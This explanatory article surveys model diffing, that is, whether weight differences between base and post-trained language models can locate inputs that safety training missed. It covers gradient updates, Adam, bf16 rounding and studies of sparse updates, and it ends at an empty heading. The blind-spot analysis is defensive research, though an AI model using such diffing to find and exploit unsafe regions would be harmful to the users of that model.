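# Using weight differences between fine-tuned and base models to find what safety training left unchanged

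## What does it mean to compare a safety-tuned model with its base?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers make one in two steps. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, called the tuned model. One part of post-training, safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The tuned model has the same architecture as the base model, and its weights (the numbers set during training) started at the base model's values, so anyone who has both models can compare their weights to see what post-training changed.

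Safety researchers care about this comparison because safety training uses a limited set of examples, while users can type anything. A harmful request in a rare language or an odd format may get an answer that the same request in plain English would not. Ordinary testing finds such gaps only where a tester thinks to look. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises standard evaluations for measuring what their designers had in mind and missing unexpected changes. Researchers hope that a comparison with the base model would point to the gaps directly, so that a developer could list them before anyone exploits them. *Model diffing*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, suggests more cautiously that the comparison might show whether a model has internalised safe behaviour or only carries a superficial patch.

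### How a model turns text into a prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German example in *Speech and Language Processing*.

The embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. For each token in the input, the model looks up that token's row and uses it as the starting vector at that position. The small model in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each, about 38.6 million numbers in all.

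The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward network works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector h at each position:

h ← h + attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

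h ← h + feedforward(h)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe attention as moving information from one token's stream into another's. An activation is a vector the model computes at some layer for a given input, such as the state of the residual stream after layer 10.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the answer comes from the vector at the last position after the final layer. An output matrix converts that vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the process again. In the Calvin University model, the output matrix is the same table that reads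 tokens in, a design called tied embeddings.

The embedding, attention, feedforward and output matrices consist of weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The model computes new activations and logits for every input.

### From base model to tuned model

During pretraining the model predicts each token of a text in turn. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

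Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour one of two replies to the same request, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO) in open models. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money, where the preferred reply refuses and the rejected one suggests fake expense reports. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Maths and programming problems suit this stage because a program can check the answers.

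Safety examples can be included in any of these stages. Each stage continues to adjust the same weights, and no separate part of the network holds what the model learned from safety training.

### Weights, activations and outputs

The weight difference is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's, entry by entry:

Δ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, and Δ is the tuned model's θ minus the base model's. If one weight is 0.4210 in the base model and 0.4213 in the tuned model, its entry in Δ is 0.0003. An entry of zero means the weight finished tuning at its original value. Computing Δ requires both sets of weights, but not running either model on any inputs.

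The main difficulty is linking weight differences to specific content. In a standard model, nearly every weight outside the embedding matrix is used to process every input, so a change of 0.0003 in a feedforward matrix does not correspond to a particular topic or language. Embedding rows are an exception, since each belongs to a single token.

To compare activations instead, the researcher runs the same text x through both models and subtracts the base model's activation from the tuned model's at the same layer and position, a_tuned(x) − a_base(x). This still requires both sets of weights, because the researcher has to run the models and record their activations. It also requires a collection of texts.

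Outputs are the easiest to get. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits, their scores for each possible next token, across many contexts and combines the differences into ranked lists of the tokens most important for the fine-tuned model. Comparing written answers requires only the ability to send prompts to both models, which a company can offer through a web interface without releasing the weights. Simple methods can work well. When Kempf and colleagues compared several approaches, an improved baseline in which a language model describes the differences in ordinary prose performed about as well as a method that used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into interpretable features.

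Comparing a model's activations before and after tuning can lead to different conclusions from comparing its outputs. Laubrock gave German texts to six base models and their tuned versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the two groups well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, on a scale where zero means no ability to tell the groups apart. A researcher who saw only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the information needed to separate the texts.

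The weight difference between the two models reflects everything post-training did, but it doesn't show which inputs each change affects. Comparing activations or outputs shows how the models differ on particular inputs, but only on those someone thought to run, so it can miss unknown gaps. Much of the research on this problem tries to derive a list of inputs from the weight difference.

The name "model diffing" comes from software engineering, where reviewers read a "diff" of the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. An early public account, evhub's 2019 forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, presents it as a way to track how a model's concepts change during training.

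The term now covers a family of methods, including the crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues, which are used to find concepts that two models share or that only one of them has. Crosscoders can also compare models with no common origin, but finding out what post-training changed in a model requires its base. Developers have the bases of their own models, but outsiders often don't have access to them. For example, Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released the base of Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model.

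### The difference contains more than safety training

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-tuned version gives the combined changes from all post-training, which developers use mainly to make a model useful. Subtraction therefore doesn't isolate the changes from safety training, even when both models are public.

The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data along with the models, so we can see how much of the training concerned safety. The 7-billion-weight "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through SFT on 2.27 million examples. About 90,000 (4%) came from safety datasets, while roughly 72% were maths, science and code. In the DPO stage, 6% of the 200,000 prompts concerned safety, and the list of roughly 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning has no safety category. If a weight changed during this training, the change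 most likely had little to do with refusals.

Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, allow a finer comparison. The appendix of *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training for several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. With these the total splits exactly into stages:

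θ_final − θ_base = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_final − θ_DPO)

The split is informative because safety does not improve steadily from one stage to the next. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints harmful requests from two benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each final answer substantively helped with the request. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe. "Instruct" is the version that answers without written reasoning.

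| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Nearly all the improvement came with SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and on AILuminate both finished worse than after SFT. Comparing only the base and final models would hide this reversal. Laubrock also found that the judgments of authorship changed at the SFT stage in the two models with checkpoints for each stage.

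Comparing a model before and after a single training stage doesn't isolate safety training either. The SFT difference for Olmo 3 Think reflects training on maths as well as refusals, and training on other subjects can change how safe a model is. Ettinger and colleagues also made "RL-Zero" models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model in areas such as maths, code and instruction following, but not safety. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates for these models from 10.3% for the instruction-following model to 55.7% for the one labelled General, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Some of the low rates may reflect poor answers rather than caution, since a useless reply to a harmful request counts as safe. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer would have to train the model twice, once with the safety examples and once without, and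 compare the results.

The base model may also already have been trained on some of what post-training teaches. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, added instruction data and reasoning traces to a late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining. The final SFT checkpoint of the Think version is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. Its weight difference from the base is therefore an average of the two runs' differences, and a weight will show up as changed even if it moved in only one run.

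### Three meanings of "unreached"

The claim that safety training never reached an input can mean three things, and an argument is invalid if it switches between them.

An input may be absent from the training data. For example, a user might ask in Welsh how to open a neighbour's parcel without leaving a trace, when post-training included no Welsh. Users rarely repeat a training example word for word, so it is more useful to ask whether the training data covered an input region, which is a set of inputs that share a feature such as a token, language, format or topic.

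"Unchanged" can mean that the model's computation on an input stayed the same. For example, given "The capital of France is", the tuned model produces nearly the same activations as the base model and also answers "Paris". Because the model uses the same weights for every input, almost any training will shift the activations a little for almost any text, so a researcher has to decide how small a shift counts as no change.

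Or it can mean that the model responds unsafely to the input, for example by writing a forged doctor's note when a user asks for one to get a week off work.

None of these guarantees the others. Training on English refusals changes weights that a model also uses for Welsh, so the model may well refuse the Welsh request. Behaviour that safety training left alone is not always dangerous. Naming the capital of France is harmless, and even on harmful requests the Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers in well under half of cases. The forged note might come from a model whose training data covered such requests but taught it the wrong response. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports several samples in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and finds that safety benchmark scores fell after DPO.

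A developer wants to find blind spots, which are input regions where the tuned model behaves unsafely because safety training did not take effect there. The comparison with the base model bears most directly on which inputs were absent from the training data and which ones the model still processes as before. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can identify either kind of input. Even if it can, the weight difference alone cannot show whether the model is unsafe on those inputs.

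## Why would a weight change record which inputs were trained on?

Each training step changes a model's weights in a way that depends directly on that step's inputs. In the simplest setting, if an input has nothing in common with the training inputs, a layer responds to it exactly as it did before training. If this held for real language models, we could use a weight difference to find which inputs post-training had missed, but it fails in almost every layer for several reasons.

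### Each update contains a copy of the input

Most of a model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector x by a matrix W to give an output y = Wx. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the target. A procedure called backpropagation then computes an error signal g for each layer, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each entry of y increased. Plain gradient descent updates the matrix as follows:

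W ← W − η g xᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The term g xᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ times xⱼ. Each row is a multiple of x, so the step adds a scaled copy of the input to each row of W. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) notes that this holds for any fully connected layer, including layers in networks with non-linear units.

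In a language model, each token in the text contributes its own outer product to the weight update. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) call the effect on the first feedforward matrix "imprinting", because the update adds or subtracts copies of the vectors that entered the layer. In one example, they edited a model to answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". When they translated the update to one such matrix back into vocabulary, they got the word "team", which reflected what the layer had been processing.

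Adding up all the steps gives the layer's total weight change, and multiplying that by a new input z gives the change in the layer's response:

ΔW = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

ΔW z = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜ (xₜ · z)

The dot product xₜ · z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. When it is zero, the vectors are orthogonal. If z is orthogonal to every training input, every term in the sum is zero, so ΔW z = 0. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this result for linear layers and trace the underlying mathematics to the 1960s. Equivalently, each row of ΔW lies in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding those inputs.

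### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Take a layer with three inputs and one output, and train it on (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Suppose the error signals and learning rate are such that training adds 0.2 times the first vector and 0.1 times the second:

ΔW = 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 1, 0) = (0.3, 0.1, 0)

| New input z | Change in response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Orthogonal to both training inputs |
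| (0, 1, 1) | 0.1 | Its middle entry overlaps with (1, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | Equals (1, 1, 0) minus (1, 0, 0) |

Even in this ideal case, ΔW does not reveal the training set. The response to (0, 1, 0) changed although training never included it. The same ΔW could have come from a single training input, (3, 1, 0), multiplied by 0.1. Irie and colleagues note more generally that one weight matrix can be broken down into inputs and error signals in more than one way.

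A training input can also leave almost no trace. If the model's prediction is already right, the error signal and the update are both close to zero. According to Katz and colleagues, the error on the correct token in next-token training is its predicted probability minus one, so a base model that already gives that token a probability of 0.99 has an error of only −0.01. An unchanged response therefore doesn't prove that an input was absent from training.

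### Training data soon fills the space

The exact result is useful when there are few training inputs, as in model editing. Editing methods such as MEMIT insert facts by solving an equation for the weight change, without ordinary training. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) proves that the rank of the change (the number of independent directions in it) equals the number of edited facts, provided the vectors for those facts are independent. Anyone with the weights from before and after the edit could then count the facts.

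However, a layer whose inputs have d entries has only d independent input directions. Once training has included d independent input vectors, they span the whole space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

Privacy research shows how sharp this limit can be. *DAGER* (2024) presents a method for reconstructing private text from a gradient, the update direction computed from a batch of examples. The method checks which tokens' vectors lie in the gradient's span. On GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, it scored 98.0 out of 100 for word overlap when reconstructing batches of 32 film-review sentences, but only 2.8 with batches of 64. On Llama 2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, it still scored 99.7 with batches of 128.

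The link can survive many training steps. *DAGER* also reports a score of 95.4 on GPT-2 using the combined weight change from ten passes over 16 sentences. Some information also survives beyond the limit. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) recovered meaningful text from single gradients over as many as 128 examples by combining several weaker clues, although their method does not guarantee exact recovery.

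Post-training uses far more inputs. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data has 2.27 million examples, so even one token from each would give more than 500 tokens for each of the 4,096 directions in a model as wide as Llama 2 7B. Fewer than 0.2% of those tokens would need to be linearly independent to span every direction.

Model editing methods face the same problem when they try to leave some inputs unaffected. *AlphaEdit* (2024) projects each edit onto directions orthogonal to the activations it aims to protect, which in theory leaves the model's responses to them unchanged. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) shows that relatively few activations can leave no such directions. In GPT2-XL, the relevant vectors have 6,400 entries, so 6,400 linearly independent ones are enough, while the editing method MEMIT protects activations from 44 million tokens.

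*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) confirms that in practice there are typically no orthogonal directions left. *AlphaEdit* therefore treats directions that the protected activations barely use as if they were unused. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, this method disturbed protected knowledge more and more, often exceeding the disturbance from MEMIT, which has no orthogonality constraint. A search for inputs that post-training missed would need a similar cutoff. It could find inputs that overlap only weakly with the training data, but small effects on those inputs can add up over thousands of steps.

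### Adam and weight decay break the link in other ways

The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a related method, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and then updates the weight:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Adam corrects m and v for starting at zero, so on the first step m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Their ratio is about +1 or −1, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by about the same amount.

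As another example, one step of plain gradient descent on x = (1, 2, 0) might change the weights by (0.1, 0.2, 0), which is a multiple of x. The input z = (2, −1, 0) is orthogonal to x, so its response changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Adam would change the weights by roughly (0.1, 0.1, 0), which is not a multiple of x, so the response to z changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

The approximation is less accurate at later steps, because m and v mix gradients from many batches, but it still holds fairly well. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates Adam into its use of signs and its adjustment for noisy gradients, and finds that the signs matter far more. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) replaces Adam's separate step sizes with one shared size at each step and gets very similar performance.

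Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, showed that the choice of optimizer can affect how a model classifies new inputs. When a linear classifier starts from zero, plain gradient descent always keeps its weights in the span of the training data, while Adam can settle on a solution outside it. On a dataset they constructed to show the difference, plain gradient descent classified new examples perfectly and Adam could do barely better than guessing.

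Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, analysed a three-dimensional case in which the data never varied along one direction, a combination of all three input entries. Plain gradient descent left the model's weight in that direction at its starting value, but a simplified version of Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients changed it. If a single entry is zero in every training example, as the third entry is in x = (1, 2, 0), the gradient for its weight is exactly zero and Adam doesn't change that weight.

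Many training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, regardless of the inputs. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, that number is 0.999999. Over 10,000 steps, a weight of 0.4210 that received no gradient would shrink by about 1%, to 0.4168, unless rounding removed such small steps. The weight difference would then include a change that no training input caused. Decay leaves a recognisable pattern, however, because it shrinks all such weights in the same proportion.

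### Earlier layers change what later layers process

Suppose that a layer's weight change really is orthogonal to z, so that ΔW z = 0. The layer may still give a different output, because training also changed the layers before it. If those layers now produce z + δ where they used to produce z, the change in output is

(W + ΔW)(z + δ) − Wz = Wδ + ΔW δ

Suppose the layer in the worked example began with weights W = (2, 1, 1), so its response to (0, 0, 1) was 1. If earlier layers now produce (0.1, 0, 1), the response is 1.23. The original weights account for 0.2 of the 0.23 increase, and the changes to the layer's weights account for only 0.03. Checking layers one at a time would therefore miss most of the effect.

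The same drift complicates the sum for ΔW. Each xₜ is the vector that entered the layer at step t, and it depended on the earlier layers' weights at that step. Those weights have since changed, so the final model produces different vectors from the same training text. Irie and colleagues avoided this problem by saving every layer's inputs while they trained small networks, and they note that their analysis does not work on an already trained model.

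### Shared weights serve many inputs

Training on one kind of input can change how a network responds to another, because both use the same weights. Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it only on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In one case, it classified a clear "1" as a "3". Their records showed that this image overlapped strongly with training pictures of dresses, which happened to have the label 3. The overlap between digits and clothing was more widespread in the later layers, where the network no longer works on raw pixels.

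For one weight, the outer-product formula reads

ΔWᵢⱼ = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜ,ᵢ xₜ,ⱼ

Activations inside a language model usually have many non-zero entries, so a typical token contributes to changes in a large share of the weights in a matrix. The change in one weight during post-training may combine small contributions from maths problems, code and refusals, so it does not show that training included any particular input.

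An unchanged weight is hardly more informative. It may have stayed the same because xⱼ or gᵢ was always zero, because contributions cancelled out, or because rounding discarded them. It also multiplies only one entry of the activation vector, while thousands of neighbouring weights multiply the others.

### The input embedding is the exception

The embedding matrix reserves a row of weights for each token. Looking up a token's row is the same as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The one-hot vectors of different tokens are orthogonal. Boué (2025) shows in *Deep learning for pedestrians* that each row's gradient is the sum of the error signals from the positions where its token appeared, so a token that never appeared has a gradient of exactly zero. *Exact gradient updates in time independent of output size* (2016) uses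 this property to save computation by skipping the rows for absent tokens.

Most of the complications above do not arise for the embedding matrix. Its inputs are one-hot vectors, which no earlier layer can alter, and Adam does not move weights whose gradient has always been zero. The training inputs span the whole space only if they include every token in the vocabulary. Weight decay can still shrink an unused row, but the row keeps its direction, so we can still identify it as unused by comparing it with the base model. Tied embeddings are a more serious problem, because the model also uses the same rows to score output tokens, and they receive gradients from that too.

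If the input and output embeddings are not tied, an unchanged input embedding row is therefore evidence that training never included its token as an input. This evidence applies only to single tokens. A harmful request that training never covered may consist entirely of common English words, whose rows training will have updated.

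## How many weights does post-training leave unchanged?

Outside the embedding matrix, a single unchanged weight reveals little about any particular input. A large set of unchanged weights might seem more informative, since it could be a part of the model that safety training did not change. Published estimates of how many weights remain unchanged range from almost none to 96%. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count changes and how model files store numbers.

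### Almost every matrix changes slightly

A tensor is a single array of weights in a model file, such as one attention matrix in one layer. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), Wang compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training left only 2 of 339 tensors byte-for-byte identical in Qwen2.5-7B, both small bias vectors, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. A tensor with millions of entries counts as different if just one of them changes, so these counts don't establish Wang's conclusion that post-training "shifts every parameter".

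The changes were also small. Wang measured the relative change in each tensor:

relative change = ‖W_tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 |

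Wang also found that the cosine similarity between tuned and base layers was at least 0.99, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. This adds little to what the table shows, because a change 10% as large as the original weights, at right angles to them, still leaves a cosine of 0.995. Longer training can move a model much further. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B on code, has a cosine of only 0.64 with that base model.

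Wang suggests that heavier preference training explains the larger changes in the Llama 3.2 models, but warns that the models also differ in other ways. Results from the one model with a published breakdown by stage suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes weights more than preference training does. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found that SFT changed the weights of OLMo 2 1B by 9.8% of their size, DPO by 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%.

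The size of a weight change doesn't show how much it matters. Altaf added random noise to each weight matrix in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the change post-training had made to that matrix. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The post-trained model, tested in its own chat format, scored 64.5%.

Altaf also found that the OLMo 2 1B SFT model was not fine-tuned from the obvious base. The cosine between the two was 0.00, and the true parent was a checkpoint on a separate branch of the model's repository. Subtracting the wrong base would give a plausible-looking weight difference that had nothing to do with post-training.

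### Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. They call the weights that changed, roughly 5% to 30% of the model, a "subnetwork".

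The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix, but the layer normalization weights hardly changed. The researchers repeated two training runs while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals on average and matched them on 94.0% of weights in one case and 90.5% in the other. Much of that agreement was guaranteed, because the frozen weights had not changed in the original runs either.

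These findings conflict with Wang's less than they seem to, because Wang counted tensors while Mukherjee and colleagues counted individual weights. The two counts can differ greatly. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model during reinforcement learning and found that a typical update changed only 0.6% of the stored weights, yet about 94% of tensors contained at least one changed weight.

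Wang's comparisons are also between the base model and the finished one, so they include changes from supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this stage left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. We still need to explain why so many weights stay the same during reinforcement learning.

### Rounding hides small changes

Developers usually release models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size, and near a weight w it is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. Software rounds each new value to the nearest bf16 number, so a change registers only if it exceeds half the gap. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that rounding always removes changes smaller than |w|/512 and removes some changes of up to |w|/256.

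Between 0.25 and 0.5, for example, bf16 numbers are about 0.00195 apart. The weights 0.4210 and 0.4213 from the earlier example would both round to 0.421875, so their stored difference would be zero instead of 0.0003.

Reinforcement learning usually takes much smaller steps than this. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports a median weight magnitude of 0.025 and an Adam step of roughly 0.000001 for a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Half the gap between adjacent BF16 values at that magnitude is about 0.00006, so a typical weight would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

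Whether those steps add up depends on the training software. Most systems keep a second copy of each weight in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Small steps accumulate in that copy and can eventually change the bf16 value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps. If the software keeps only bf16 weights, it discards each small step. Altaf's first fine-tuning runs worked this way, and 77% to 98% of their weights never changed.

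Measurements during training confirm that rounding hides most of the changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Hu and colleagues compared number formats within one reinforcement learning run:

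| Number format | Weights changed by a typical update |
|---|---|
| fp32 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

fp16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so it can represent smaller changes than bf16. These figures are for single updates. More bf16 weights change over a whole run, because their small steps accumulate in the fp32 copy.

This evidence undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' inference that about 70% of the weights in one model remained "untouched" throughout training. Training more likely adjusted almost all of them, but by too little to appear in the saved file. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in fp32 eliminated the sparsity.

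### A more careful count

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 numbers are closer together than that, so this rule misses some real changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that scales with the weight. They counted a weight as unchanged if

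|w_new − w_old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w_old|, |w_new|)

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than this tolerance, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical in both models. By this test, supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. The table shows some of the results.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
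|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Reinforcement learning, maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, maths | 68.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed subjects | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 91.7% |

Both Qwen3-14B runs started from the same base model and trained on maths, so the subject matter cannot explain the gap between them. The learning rate probably explains some of it. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically needs a lower rate than supervised fine-tuning, and their runs became unstable above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

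Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights more to the training text. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, which already have a high probability, so less needs to change. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these comparisons use public checkpoints whose exact training settings are unknown, so the effects of the text and the learning rate are hard to separate.

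The count also depends on how far a weight must move to be considered changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its tensor's weights. By this measure, 200 steps of reinforcement learning changed none of the weights in a 14-billion-weight model.

### Do the changes avoid the most important directions?

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding reveals an existing pattern rather than creating it. Their account concerns the principal directions of a weight matrix. A weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a factor called a singular value. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, and changing them tends to affect the model's outputs most.

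In their "Three-Gate Theory", reinforcement learning keeps each step small enough that the model's outputs change little. The structure left by pretraining then directs the step away from the principal directions, and rounding hides the smallest changes. They point out that their software keeps weights in fp32 during training, so small steps could accumulate anywhere, and some weights would stay unchanged only if training consistently moved them less than others.

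The researchers tested this by identifying "principal weights", the entries that contribute most to the principal directions. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding could produce much the same result, because principal weights are often large and a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. When the researchers excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap with the changed weights fell further, which both explanations predict.

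In another experiment, the researchers rotated or reordered parts of two layers in ways that left the model's behaviour the same. Two training runs from the same base normally change many of the same weights. This overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the structure left by pretraining determines where changes occur. But rotating a matrix also changes the size of its individual entries, which affects which updates rounding hides.

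A more direct test restricted which weights could change. After 320 steps, a model that trained only its principal weights averaged 53.8% on four maths benchmarks. Training only the other half of the weights gave 55.4%, and training all of them gave 57.4%. This supports the idea that principal weights are less useful for reinforcement learning, although the difference is small and comes from a single model. Both rounding and the base model's structure probably affect where changes appear, but these experiments do not clearly separate their effects.

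### What remains of the subnetwork claim

Different training runs tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. With different training data, 67.1% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% by chance. Measured from the other run, the overlap was 26.7%, compared with 14.6% by chance. Zhu and colleagues also found more overlap than expected by chance among five runs that used different data and algorithms.

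Some of this overlap would occur even without a special subnetwork. Two runs from the same base start with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change in bf16. The runs may also change those weights in unrelated ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning models layer by layer and found that their weight changes were nearly orthogonal, so the changes had little in common beyond their positions.

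Training only the weights that change is enough for learning, but training other sets can work almost as well. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. This method also leaves most weights unchanged. Training all the weights reached 35.5% on a reasoning test, training only those that had changed in a previous run reached 35.1%, and training a random selection of the same size reached 32.9%.

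Later work from the Mukherjee group takes a similar view. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured each weight's Fisher value, which is high if small changes to the weight strongly affect the probabilities of the model's own answers. They proved that a weight's average gradient gᵢ is limited by its Fisher value Fᵢ:

|gᵢ| ≤ (strength of the training signal) × √Fᵢ

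Before training began, they then used these values to choose which weights to update. Updating 0.1% of the weights in a small Qwen3 model achieved 85% of the maths improvement from full training, and updating 5% achieved 99%. Zhang and colleagues note that more than one subset of weights may be useful. Learning can therefore rely on a small part of the model, but that part isn't fixed, and full training also changes other weights.

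### Why measures of rank need a noise baseline

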